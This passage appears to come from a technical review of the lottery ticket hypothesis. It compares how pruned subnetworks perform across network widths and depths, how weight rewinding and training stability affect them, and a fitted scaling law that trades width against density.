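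This comparison covers only two doublings of width, and neither starts from the normal width. Keeping the number of remaining weights fixed while widening the network also means pruning a larger fraction, so a badly fitting mask is more likely to remove something important. This may be part of the benefit of a wide ticket, since a wider network has more places to put the same number of weights and choosing the right ones matters more.

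### Whether wider networks are easier to match

Adnan and colleagues claim that the permuted mask performs closer to the ticket as networks widen, and their results support this. At 97% sparsity and epoch 25 on CIFAR-10, permuting the mask recovered 13% of the naive mask's shortfall at normal width and 69% at sixteen times the width. On CIFAR-100 the share rose from 32% to 55%.

They also say that the permuted mask's lead over the naive one grows with width. This holds in all four pairs with equal weight counts, but the lead does not grow steadily when sparsity and rewinding point are held fixed. From the narrowest network to the widest, it is 0.46, 1.43, 0.67 and 0.59 points on CIFAR-10, and 2.39, 2.43, 2.62 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. At 90% and 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, it falls with every increase in width. At 97% sparsity on CIFAR-100 with rewinding to epoch 100, it grows steadily from 3.3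 points to 4.1, partly because the naive mask does badly from such a late start.

They attribute the permuted mask's progress to the algorithm pairing units more accurately in a wider network, as the lower loss barrier suggests. But the barrier can fall even without matching. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of separately trained networks without reordering any units. At 32 times its normal width, the averaged ResNet-20 was only 2.7 points less accurate than the originals on CIFAR-10. It was 5.1 points less accurate when units were reordered to make the weights as similar as possible, though both figures varied a lot between runs.

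According to Ito and colleagues, features from two very wide networks can share the same weights with little interference, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two originals. A low barrier in a wide network is therefore weak evidence that the units are well paired. The accuracy of the permuted mask is better evidence. On CIFAR-100, the naive mask is still 2.1 points behind the permuted mask at the greatest width, so width alone does not make the order of the units irrelevant.

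Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, had already moved masks between networks, using the standard loop with rewinding to epoch 5. On CIFAR-10 they pruned one VGG-16, reordered the neurons of a second to match it, and applied the first network's mask to the second. The second network matched the dense network's accuracy through up to 12 rounds of pruning, which left about 7% of the weights. Without reordering, it fell short at every sparsity. The transferred mask also worked at higher sparsities than one-shot pruning of the second network.

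This result is stronger than the one Adnan and colleagues got with ResNet-20 at normal width, perhaps partly because VGG-16's layers are much wider. Their VGG-11 results are consistent with this explanation. At 90% sparsity with rewinding to epoch 50, the permuted mask scored 91.0%, compared with 91.1% for the ticket and 89.8% for the naive mask.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how consistent the pairings were. They matched two networks directly, and also matched each to a third network to get an indirect pairing. As the networks widened, the barrier after indirect matching fell, but the direct and indirect pairings did not become more alike. So wide networks may have many pairings that work reasonably well, rather than one correct pairing that becomes easier to find. That would still help a permuted mask, because an approximate match would do less damage.

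A mask can also transfer to another dataset, though the evidence is mixed. In a longer version of their study, Adnan and colleagues used masks found on CIFAR-10 to train normal-width ResNet-20s on photographs of house numbers. The permuted mask beat the naive one by 0.9 to 1.9 points with rewinding to epoch 20, but did slightly worse at two of the three sparsities with rewinding to epoch 10.

### ResNet-50 on ImageNet

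Adnan and colleagues ran the same comparison on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but only at its normal width. The table shows the accuracies with rewinding to epoch 25 of 80, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Sparsity | Ticket | Naive mask | Permuted mask | Share of the naive mask's shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.16% | 68.94% | 69.85% | 28% |
| 90% | 70.74% | 64.77% | 66.37% | 27% |
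| 95% | 68.07% | 60.77% | 62.77% | 27% |

Rewinding to epoch 10 gave slightly better tickets, but rearranging the mask then recovered only 13% to 20% of the shortfall. All three versions did much worse when rewound to epoch 50, probably because too little training was left. The results don't include epoch 0, so they don't show how much rewinding helped.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 95% sparsity, the ticket leads the naive mask by 7.3 points, about the same as its lead in the smallest ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 at 97%. ResNet-50 is far larger than that ResNet-20, so size alone does not eliminate the ticket's advantage. ImageNet is also a much harder task, with many more errors left to remove. The naive mask makes 1.23 times as many errors as the ticket, close to the ratio on CIFAR-100.

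Adnan and colleagues suggest that the permuted mask recovers so little because the units were poorly matched. They used only a small part of the training images to pair the units, and the loss barrier stayed higher than on CIFAR. Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to remove the barrier on ImageNet, though reordering the units cut it by 67%. When Adnan and colleagues doubled the width of the dense ResNet-50, the barrier fell by nearly 57%. They did not train sparse networks at that width, so it is still unknown whether the permuted mask would work better in a wider ResNet-50, or whether that network's own ticket would still be seven points ahead.

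## Deeper networks and ImageNet

The ResNet-50 tickets that led by about seven points started from weights that had already been trained for 25 epochs. When researchers first tried the lottery ticket experiment on deeper networks and on ImageNet, in 2018 and 2019, they reset the weights to step 0, and the tickets did hardly better than the same masks with new weights. Frankle and Carbin had already met this problem in their deepest networks, where IMP found winning tickets at higher learning rates only if they added warmup, which means starting with a very small learning rate and raising it gradually.

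### Failures at step 0

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, traced the problem to the learning rate. They pruned two networks on CIFAR-10 and trained each resulting subnetwork both from its original starting weights and from new ones. They did this at a learning rate of 0.1, the usual choice for this dataset, and at 0.01. The table gives their results for one-shot pruning at 80% sparsity, averaged over five runs.

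| Network | Learning rate | Dense network | Ticket, reset | Same mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

At the low learning rate of 0.01, the original weights add 0.7 points for VGG-16 and 1.2 for ResNet-50, but they add nothing measurable at the usual rate of 0.1. Every network also does worse at the low rate, so a mask with new weights trained at 0.1 beats the ticket trained at 0.01 in both architectures. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the trained weights close to their starting values, which would explain why those values matter only at the low rate.

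On ImageNet, they tried only new starting weights. After they removed 60% of ResNet-50's convolutional weights, the sparse network reached 73.7% accuracy, or 74.9% with a longer schedule, against 76.2% for the dense network. When they kept the trained values and trained a little longer, the same sparse network reached 76.1%. The sparse network therefore had enough weights to nearly match the dense one, but training it from new starting weights did not reach that accuracy.

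Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the original starting weights at this scale. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, on English-to-German translation. To make each mask, they gradually removed weights during a single training run, with final sparsities ranging from 50% to 98%. They then trained each masked network again from its original starting weights and from new ones. At each sparsity, they made five masks for the Transformer and trained each five times, and made three masks for ResNet-50 and trained each three times.

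No restarted network matched the one pruned during training, and the gap widened with sparsity. Doubling the training steps helped the networks restarted with new weights, but they still fell short. Good sparse networks did exist, as Liu and colleagues had also found. With a longer schedule and lighter pruning of the first and last layers, Gale and colleagues got 76.52% accuracy from ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity, only 0.17 points below the dense network. They thought the tickets most likely failed because of the size of the models and the difficulty of the tasks.

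Their experiment differs from the standard loop in two ways that weaken this conclusion. The masks came from one gradual pruning run, in which removed weights could return, rather than from repeated rounds of training, pruning and resetting. They also reset the weights only to step 0. The failure could have come from either a poor search for masks or the wrong starting point.

### Going back to epoch 4

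For ResNet-50, the result depended on the starting point. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale*, an early version of their *Stabilizing* paper, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) kept the learning rates unchanged and rewound the weights to a point slightly after the start of training. On CIFAR-10, they rewound VGG-19 to step 1,000 of 112,000 and ResNet-20 to step 500 of 30,000, about 1.4 epochs in each case. Both networks now had winning tickets at the ordinary learning rate. Rewinding VGG-19 to step 100 gave most of the benefit, although by that step it had trained on less than a fifth of the images.

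The dense ResNet-50 reached 76.14% accuracy on ImageNet after 90 epochs of training. The table shows the results of one-shot pruning from different starting weights, averaged over three runs.

| Starting weights | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random values | 74.79% | 73.43% | 72.31% | 69.32% |
| Epoch 0 | 74.78% | 73.62% | 72.24% | 69.43% |
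| Epoch 2 | 75.52% | 74.69% | 73.81% | 71.20% |
| Epoch 4 | 76.14% | 75.96% | 75.35% | 73.18% |
| Epoch 8 | 76.22% | 75.99% | 75.61% | 73.57% |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so the original starting weights did not help here. Epoch 4 is 4.4% of the way through training, and rewinding to it brings the network at 70% sparsity within 0.2 points of the dense one, which counts as matching under the usual margins. Rewinding to an earlier epoch loses accuracy, and rewinding to a later one adds little. The gain from rewinding to epoch 4 instead of epoch 0 rises with sparsity, from 1.4 points in the first column to 3.8 in the last. In ResNet-20, by contrast, the gain at a fixed sparsity shrank as the network widened. Even with rewinding, the network at 90% sparsity still ends about three points below the dense one.

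Iterative pruning did better. Frankle and colleagues removed 20% of the weights per round and, to save computation, chose which weights to remove at epoch 45 instead of epoch 90. The network kept 76.1% accuracy at 79% sparsity and stayed within a percentage point of the dense network up to 89%. When they pruned iteratively but reset the weights to their values at step 0, the network barely beat one with new random weights. Iterative pruning alone would therefore probably not have made Gale and colleagues' ResNet-50 tickets succeed, but rewinding might have. These image experiments do not settle what went wrong with the Transformer.

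To find out why a few epochs make such a difference, Frankle and colleagues trained a ticket alone and measured how far its weights ended up from the same weights trained inside the dense network, using the same data order. When they reset ResNet-20 to step 0, the ticket's weights moved at right angles to their movement in the dense network. A mask with its entries shuffled did no worse. When they reset to step 500 instead, the two paths were much more alike, and accuracy improved at about the same reset point. Lenet's tickets stayed close to the dense network's path even when reset to step 0.

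In the final version of the paper, they also trained each subnetwork twice on differently ordered data. The two runs of a Lenet ticket ended with weights 2.8 times closer together than the two runs of a random subnetwork, while tickets from ResNet-20 at its standard learning rate ended no closer than random subnetworks. This suggests that a ticket works when training reliably leads it to the same solution. But distance between weights is a crude measure, because networks with different weights can behave alike.

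### A test of stability

In their 2020 work on linear mode connectivity, Frankle and colleagues replaced distance with a measure of what lies between two solutions. They call the randomness in a training run SGD noise. It comes from the order of the examples and from random changes to the images, such as shifts and flips. Their test, instability analysis, asks whether this noise affects which solution a network reaches:

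1. Train a network to step $k$ and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end with different SGD noise.
3. Mix the two sets of weights in 30 different proportions and measure the error of each mixture.
4. Compute the error barrier, a version of the loss barrier that uses the error rate: the highest error along the way minus the average error of the two trained copies.

Two solutions are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, meaning that error stays low along the straight line joining them. Frankle and colleagues count a network as stable at step $k$ if the barrier is below 2 percentage points. The two copies share their weights up to step $k$, so their units don't need to be aligned first. Adnan and colleagues did align units, for networks with different random starts.

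At step 0, only Lenet passed, with a barrier of less than one point. For every other network, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing, but all of these networks became stable later in training. The next table combines these results with the accuracy of tickets that start from step 0. Sparsity is 83% for ResNet-20, 98.5% for VGG-16 and 70% for ResNet-50. Inception-v3 is another large ImageNet network. The last two columns give the share of training after which each network became stable.

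| Network | Dense | Ticket, reset | Random pruning | New weights | Dense network stable after | Ticket stable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 16% | 3.5% |

All four tickets are more than two points less accurate than their dense networks. The ResNet-50 ticket beats random pruning by only 0.6 points. When Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to later steps, each ticket matched the dense network's accuracy at nearly the same rewinding point at which it became stable. For ResNet-50 that was around epoch 5 of 90, while the dense network did not become stable until epoch 18. Subnetworks with random masks or new weights were unstable and inaccurate at every rewinding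 point, except for Lenet's, which were nearly stable but less accurate than its tickets.

A late starting point also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could produce stability by itself. Frankle and colleagues checked this in dense ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for the full length from step $k$, and the barriers did not change. The tickets also became stable well before training ended. At epoch 5, ResNet-50 still misclassified about 55% of the test images, compared with 24% at the end.

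Stable copies can still learn different weights. Two stable ResNet-50 tickets finished training about 27% as far from each other as the weights travel during training. However, stable copies make more similar predictions than unstable ones. Two ResNet-20 tickets trained from step 0 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. Once the tickets were stable, they disagreed on about 350, a bigger drop than their improved accuracy would explain.

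The link between stability and accuracy is a correlation, and it holds best over a limited range of sparsities. Subnetworks became stable and matching at about the same rewinding point between about 49% and 87% sparsity in ResNet-20 and between about 93% and 98.5% in VGG-16. At lower sparsities, the two points could differ. Above about 87% sparsity in ResNet-20 and 99% in VGG-16, no rewinding point gave a matching subnetwork, though accuracy still improved when the subnetworks became stable.

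### Weight count is not the cause

The number of weights can't explain why resetting works in some networks and fails in others. Resetting works in Lenet, which has 266,000 weights, but fails in ResNet-20, which has 274,000. VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights, yet it has matching tickets at step 0 when its learning rate is low.

Going from Lenet to ResNet-20 changes the depth, task, optimizer and learning rate all at once. Lenet has three layers, classifies handwritten digits and trains with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0012. ResNet-20 has twenty layers, classifies small colour pictures and trains with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1.

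Changing only the learning rate schedule lets ResNet-20 tickets match the dense network's accuracy. At a rate of 0.01, Frankle and colleagues found a ticket at 8.6% density that reached 89.0% from step 0, slightly above the dense network's 88.8%. With a peak rate of 0.03 and a long warmup, the ticket reached 89.6% and the dense network 89.7%. Both schedules lowered the dense network's accuracy by at least two points compared with standard training, so these tickets match a dense network that is less accurate than usual.

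VGG-16 supports the original hypothesis better. With warmup to the usual learning rate of 0.1, the dense network scored 93.4%, close to its standard 93.7%. Its ticket kept 1.5% of the weights and scored 93.2% when trained from their original values at step 0, compared with 90.1% for random pruning and 90.7% for the ticket with new initial weights. So a fairly deep network can contain a very sparse winning ticket at initialization, with little loss in the dense network's performance. The ticket scored about half a point below the best dense result, which is the largest gap that some groups allow.

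Liu and colleagues' results also make depth look less important. Resetting worked in their 50-layer ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, an easier task than ImageNet. At the low learning rate, a ticket at 80% sparsity came within 0.2 points of the dense network and clearly beat new weights. On ImageNet, resetting failed in the same type of network at its standard learning rate. This suggests that the task and the training recipe explain the failure, but the comparison also changes the learning rate, and none of these experiments varies depth while keeping the rest fixed. Isolating depth would require training shallow and deep versions of one architecture on the same data and checking each at several learning rates.

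### Capacity and shortcuts

In 2021, Ma and colleagues came closer to separating the causes by testing networks with 0.27 to 25.6 million weights on four datasets, at learning rates from very small to very large. At low learning rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many of the networks had tickets that matched a dense network trained at the same rate. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version with 200 categories), neither ResNet-18 nor ResNet-50 had a clear ticket, though Ma and colleagues think a larger network might.

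They explain the pattern by how large the network is for its task. A network that is small for its task, such as ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, needs nearly all its weights to reach its best accuracy. A network that is very large for its task, such as VGG-16 on the same data, trains well after pruning from any starting weights, so the original ones have no advantage. MobileNet-v1 (3.2 million weights) on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 (11.2 million) on CIFAR-100 were between these extremes and came closest to meeting the strict definition.

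The first half of this explanation fits the ImageNet failures, where even ResNet-50 has little accuracy to spare. The second half depends on how heavily the network is pruned. Ma and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to about 96% sparsity, whereas Frankle and colleagues found their 2.5-point lead over new weights at 98.5% sparsity. A network that seems too large to need its original weights may not have been pruned enough.

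Ma and colleagues also let the ticket train at a different learning rate from the dense network that supplied its mask. For ResNet-20 at 91.4% sparsity, the best ticket reached 89.7% accuracy when its mask came from a dense network trained at 0.01, compared with 87.4% when the mask came from one trained at 0.1. The low rate weakens the dense network that a ticket has to match, but here it also produced a better sparse network, though one still 2.7 points behind the best dense network.

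Most deep networks have residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and these also affect tickets. Ma and colleagues tested a ResNet-32 of double width with and without its shortcuts. In the original network, iterative pruning beat one-shot pruning, and sparse networks trained best at small learning rates. Removing all the shortcuts eliminated the advantage of iterative pruning and made larger learning rates work better. Based on plots of the loss around the trained networks, they conjecture that shortcuts smooth the path to a good solution, so small steps are less likely to get stuck.

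This does not fully carry over to harder tasks. All the networks Ma and colleagues tested on the two larger datasets have shortcuts, yet one-shot pruning beat iterative pruning there and small rates did not help. Frankle and colleagues had found that iterative pruning produced the smallest tickets for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but they had rewound the weights. The difference may arise because repeated pruning helps only if each round starts from weights that lead back to the same solution. When Ma and colleagues rewound by about 5% of training, accuracy improved consistently across their networks.

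### Stable training without rewinding

If tickets fail because early training is noisy, reducing the noise should work as well as skipping the noisy part. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, tried this by increasing the batch size, the number of examples used in each weight update. Larger batches average out more of the differences between examples, and a batch containing the whole dataset has no sampling noise.

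When ResNet-20 was trained on the same data with a learning rate of 0.1, the batch size decided whether IMP could find a ticket at step 0. Each test ran 25 rounds of IMP, always resetting to step 0. With the usual batches of 128, the tickets did no better than new weights. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048, they clearly did better, and the error barrier between differently trained copies became small. Batches of 512 were borderline, and ten epochs of warmup helped.

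Maene and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so making batches sixteen times larger cut the number of training steps by the same factor, and the resulting networks performed worse than those found by rewinding. The full demonstration covers only ResNet-20 and Conv-4, a network with four convolutional layers and 2.4 million weights, although they present the result as one about large networks.

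Maene and colleagues estimated that a full set of experiments with ResNet-50 on ImageNet would take over 350 days on their two graphics processors. They ran a smaller set instead, lowering the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1. The reset ticket fell 2.0 points short of the dense network, compared with the 2.4 points that Frankle and colleagues had measured at the same density. However, the dense network's accuracy had also dropped, from 76.1% to 72.1%. This is weak evidence that resetting can work on ImageNet, since a worse dense network is easier to match. Maene and colleagues did not try vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to images, because of the computation required. The more recent *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* tested a small one.

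### Old solutions, found again

Maene and colleagues also doubt the usual interpretation of successful tickets. Following a suggestion by Evci and colleagues in 2020, they argue that a ticket does well because it retrains to nearly the same solution the network had found before pruning. They call this the "regurgitating tickets" interpretation.

If they are right, a ticket should fail when it cannot go back to an old solution. They tested this by adding a penalty to the loss:

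$$J(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{|\Theta|} \sum_{\theta_r \in \Theta} \cos^2\!\big(m \odot \theta,\; m \odot \theta_r\big).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of solutions from all earlier pruning rounds, $m$ is the current mask, and the cosine measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty pushed each new solution toward right angles with every earlier one. The tickets then lost their advantage and did about as well as masks with new weights. The penalty did not noticeably harm the masks with new weights, so it had not made training harder for every network.

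Reversing the sign of the penalty pulls the weights towards earlier solutions. With small batches, where IMP had previously failed, this produced tickets, though they did not do as well as tickets found with rewinding. Measurements without any penalty support this, since successive rounds of pruning ended in nearly perpendicular solutions with batches of 128, while the angles between solutions were very small with large batches. However, the solutions need not be in exactly the same region, since a straight line of low error joined successive rounds only at medium sparsities.

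On this account, stability matters because a ticket can return to an old solution only if SGD noise does not send it to a different one. Either rewinding or less noisy training can prevent that. The account also fits Adnan and colleagues' later finding that a mask performs poorly with another network's early weights, which lead to a different solution.

This argument does not refute the formal hypothesis, which requires only that a suitable mask exists. A ticket that returns to an old solution still trains to full accuracy from its starting weights. The argument weakens the hope of saving compute through sparse training more, because if the mask works by recording where dense training ended, its success is no evidence that anyone could have found it without that training. Maene and colleagues see no clear advantage in resetting over ordinary iterative pruning, which keeps the trained weights.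 They limit the conclusion to tickets from IMP and leave open whether another search method could find tickets that do not depend on an earlier dense solution.

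## A fitted law linking width, depth and pruning

To isolate the effect of size, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) pruned one family of networks with a single recipe, varying the width, the depth and the amount of training data. They then fitted one formula to the errors of thousands of pruned networks. The formula shows how much a change in width offsets a change in density, so it can be used to work out whether a ticket from a larger network has more or fewer weights than one from a smaller network.

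### The networks in the sweep

Most of the networks were CIFAR-10 ResNets with 8, 14, 20, 26, 50 or 98 layers. The width multiplier ranged from 1/16 to 4, doubling at each step, so the first group of layers had between 1 and 64 channels. The networks trained on either the full training set or a random subset, with subset sizes halving from 1/2 to 1/64 of the full set.

Rosenfeld and colleagues pruned every network with the standard loop, rewinding to epoch 10 of 160. They continued for up to 40 rounds, which leaves about 0.013% of the weights, but dropped any network that had become disconnected or did no better than guessing. Three runs of each configuration gave 4,301 data points. On ImageNet, they pruned ResNet-50 for up to 30 rounds at five widths, from 1/16 to 1, and with three dataset sizes. One run of each configuration gave another 274 data points.

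The sweep's range limits what it can show about scale. It covers four halvings below normal width but only two doublings above it, and on ImageNet it includes nothing wider than the ordinary ResNet-50. Rosenfeld and colleagues also left out networks that were too big for their data, stopping once extra width or depth made the dense network worse on the test images. They kept 152 of the 294 combinations of width, depth and dataset size in the full CIFAR-10 grid.

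### Three regions of the error curve

Plotted on logarithmic axes, the curve of test error against density has the same shape for every network in the sweep. At first, pruning barely raises the error above that of the dense network. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this the low-error plateau. As pruning continues, the error climbs along a straight line, which on these axes means it follows a power law. The error is proportional to $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the density and $\gamma$ is the steepness of the line. Finally, the curve flattens again at a high-error plateau, where the network has too few weights left for further pruning to do much more damage.

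Their formula for a single network joins the three regions smoothly. They write it with complex numbers, but it is equivalent to

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{np}\left[\frac{d^2 + (r p)^2}{d^2 + p^2}\right]^{\gamma/2}, \qquad \text{where } r^{\gamma} = \epsilon^{\uparrow}/\epsilon_{np}.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted error of the pruned network, $\epsilon_{np}$ the error of the dense ("not pruned") network, $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$ the error on the high plateau, and $p$ the density at which the high plateau gives way to the power law. When $d$ is large, the fraction is close to 1 and the prediction is $\epsilon_{np}$. When $d$ is close to zero, the prediction is $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$. Well into the power-law region between them, the prediction is approximately $\epsilon^{\uparrow}(p/d)^\gamma$, which depends on the dense network's quality only through $p$.

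In separate fits to each network, the slope and the high plateau were nearly the same at every width, depth and dataset size, but $p$ varied. Larger networks have the same curve as small ones, shifted towards lower densities. In this family, deeper networks therefore do not degrade more steeply as they are pruned, at least with rewinding. The evidence is weaker for depth than for width, because the fit that varies only depth uses four depths and the one that varies only width uses seven widths.

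### Trading width for density

To find the size of the shift, Rosenfeld and colleagues drew lines of constant error on a plot of width against density. Except among the densest networks, the lines were straight on logarithmic axes, and the same was true for depth. Along such a line, the quantity

$$m^* = l^{\varphi}\, w^{\psi}\, d$$

stays fixed, where $l$ is the number of layers and $w$ the width multiplier. They call $m^*$ the error-preserving invariant. Two networks with the same $m^*$ should have the same error, even if one is narrow and lightly pruned and the other wide and very sparse. Putting $m^*$ in place of $d$ gives a single law for the whole family, with $r$ defined as before:

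$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{np}\left[\frac{(m^*)^2 + (r p')^2}{(m^*)^2 + p'^2}\right]^{\gamma/2}.$$

It has five constants, which take one value each for all the networks in a family:

- $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$ is the error on the high plateau.
- $\gamma$ is the slope of the power law. Halving $m^*$ in that region multiplies the error by $2^\gamma$.
- $p'$ is the value of $m^*$ at which the high plateau ends and the power law begins.
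- $\varphi$ is the exchange rate for depth. Doubling the depth allows the density to fall by a factor of $2^\varphi$.
- $\psi$ is the exchange rate for width, and works the same way.

The dense error $\epsilon_{np}$ is an input, so someone has to train each dense network, or estimate its error some other way, before using the law to predict the error of its pruned versions. The formula does not include the size of the training set, which affects the prediction only by changing the dense error. Rosenfeld and colleagues considered this indirect effect a finding in itself.

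If the width doubles and $m^*$ stays fixed, the density can fall by a factor of $2^\psi$. The dense network has about four times as many weights, so the number remaining changes by a factor of $2^{2-\psi}$. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not print their fitted value of $\psi$, so the table uses several illustrative values. Each case starts from a normal-width ResNet-20 that keeps 10% of its 270,000 weights.

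| Illustrative $\psi$ | Density after doubling the width | Weights kept after doubling the width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54,000 |
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 38,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 27,000 |
| 2.5 | 1.8% | 19,000 |

Every row shows a sparser network with the same error, but the ticket shrinks only if $\psi$ is above 2. If $\psi$ were exactly 2, the error would depend on the number of remaining weights, regardless of the original network's width. For depth, the threshold for $\varphi$ is 1, because doubling the depth only doubles the weights.

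Rosenfeld and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks that start too wide need more weights to reach a given error. Under their formula, this can happen only if the missing value, $\psi$, is less than 2.

### The best size to start from

The law was motivated by the problem of choosing which network in a family to prune, and how far, to reach a target error with the fewest weights. The usual practice is to prune one network until its error is about to rise. According to the law, this never gives the smallest network at that error. It is better to start with a larger network, whose error before pruning is below the target, and prune it until its error rises to the target. But if the starting network is much too large, the result again has more weights than necessary.

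A little algebra shows where the optimum comes from. Away from the high plateau, the law simplifies to

$$\hat\epsilon^{\,2/\gamma} \approx \epsilon_{np}^{\,2/\gamma} + \left[\epsilon^{\uparrow}\,(p'/m^*)^{\gamma}\right]^{2/\gamma}.$$

The first term comes from the dense network and the second from pruning. Set the left side to a target error $\epsilon_k$, solve for $m^*$, and use the fact that the remaining weights are proportional to $l\,w^2 d$. The number of weights needed is then

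$$M \;\propto\; \frac{l^{\,1-\varphi}\; w^{\,2-\psi}}{\sqrt{1-(\epsilon_{np}/\epsilon_k)^{2/\gamma}}}.$$

At a fixed depth, if $\psi$ is below 2, the numerator grows with width, which increases the number of weights that must remain after pruning. The denominator is close to zero when the dense network's error is barely below the target, so such a network can lose very few weights. As the network widens and its dense error falls, the denominator rises towards 1, after which further widening barely changes it. The best width is where the two effects balance.

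Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that $\psi$ is 1.5, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the target error is 8%, and that the dense networks have errors of 7.8%, 6.5% and 5.5% at widths 1, 2 and 4. The width-2 network needs the fewest weights to reach the target. The width-4 network needs 21% more and the width-1 network 71% more, so in this example starting one doubling too narrow adds considerably more weights than starting one doubling too wide.

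Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the law's predicted minimum with the smallest pruned networks in their CIFAR-10 data. The two followed the same pattern, and their weight counts differed by at most 25%. That is accurate enough for choosing a starting width when each available width is double the previous one.

This result is a problem for the usual definition of a ticket, which only includes subnetworks on the plateau. Under the law, no network on its plateau is the smallest at its error. A subnetwork that is less accurate than its parent may be the best network of its size, even though it doesn't count as a ticket.

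The law also predicts that wider networks can be pruned to a lower density, but that their matching tickets contain more weights. If a ticket counts as matching when its error is within some fixed percentage of its parent's, the simplified formula makes its number of weights proportional to $w^{2-\psi}\,\epsilon_{np}^{-1/\gamma}$ at fixed depth. Both factors grow with width, the second because wider parents are more accurate and so harder to match. With the same invented numbers, going from width 1 to width 2 halves the ticket's density but doubles its number of weights.

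### Why Lenet looks different

Frankle and Carbin's width sweep seems to contradict this. Wider Lenets gave more accurate tickets at the same weight count, and there was no sign that a starting network could be too wide.

The two results disagree partly in appearance only. Both favour starting from a network larger than the target requires, but they differ on whether that advantage runs out. Their networks also gain weights at different rates as they widen. Doubling the width of a ResNet multiplies its weights by four, but doubling Lenet's hidden layers multiplies them by only 2.2, because the number of input pixels stays fixed. The value of $\psi$ at which widening leaves the ticket's weight count unchanged, at constant error, is therefore about 1.15 for Lenet and 2 for a ResNet. If $\psi$ were 1.5 in both, doubling the width at constant error would leave a Lenet ticket with about a fifth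 fewer weights and a ResNet ticket with about two-fifths more.

The nearly constant size of Lenet's matching tickets could also fit the law. Extra width would shrink the ticket, but matching a slightly better parent would require a larger one, and the two effects could roughly cancel. This is a guess, because Rosenfeld and colleagues did not fit their law to Lenet or any other fully connected network. Lenet's tickets were also reset to step 0, whereas the ResNets were rewound to epoch 10.

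Experiments on other image networks give some support to the idea of a best starting size. Golubeva and colleagues found that randomly pruned networks with a fixed number of weights did best at an intermediate width. Adnan and colleagues compared tickets with equal numbers of weights. On CIFAR-10, increasing the width from 4 to 8 added 0.2 points, and increasing it from 8 to 16 added nothing. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.9 and 0.7 points. None of these ticket comparisons shows a loss from extra width, so if CIFAR tickets have a best starting size at those weight counts, the comparisons had not clearly passed it.

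Language models may behave differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues contrast their result with 2020 work by Li and colleagues, who found it worthwhile to start with large Transformers and reported no such penalty for starting too large.

### How well the law fits

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the fit by relative deviation, the predicted error minus the actual error, divided by the actual error. They report its standard deviation and its mean, which shows whether the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Fitting each CIFAR-10 network separately gave a mean of 1.1% and a standard deviation of 3.4%. The joint law, which uses only five constants for all the networks, gave 0.9% and 5.8%. The next table compares this with their other joint fits. The last column gives the spread between repeated runs of the same experiment, which limits how accurate any prediction could appear.

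| Networks | Dataset | Mean deviation | Spread | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets of all depths | CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1.2% | 2.6% | single runs |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet | under 1% | under 1.3% | 1% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | under 3% | under 7% | 12% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | under 1% | under 8% | – |
| ResNet-20 | House numbers | under 2% | under 8% | about 9.5% |
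| VGG-16 | House numbers | under 4% | under 15% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | House numbers | under 4% | under 19% | 16% |

DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block. In three rows, the spread is smaller than the variation between runs because the fitted curve averages out some of the noise. The very noisy results on house numbers come mostly from extremely sparse networks. In the rows below the first, only width varies, except that the ImageNet experiments also include smaller training sets.

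The fit is good for so few constants, but too coarse to determine whether a particular ticket matches its parent. For a CIFAR-10 network with 8% error, a spread of 5.8% is nearly half a percentage point, about the same as the more lenient of the usual margins for calling a ticket matching. The law is better suited to comparing widths that differ by a factor of two or more.

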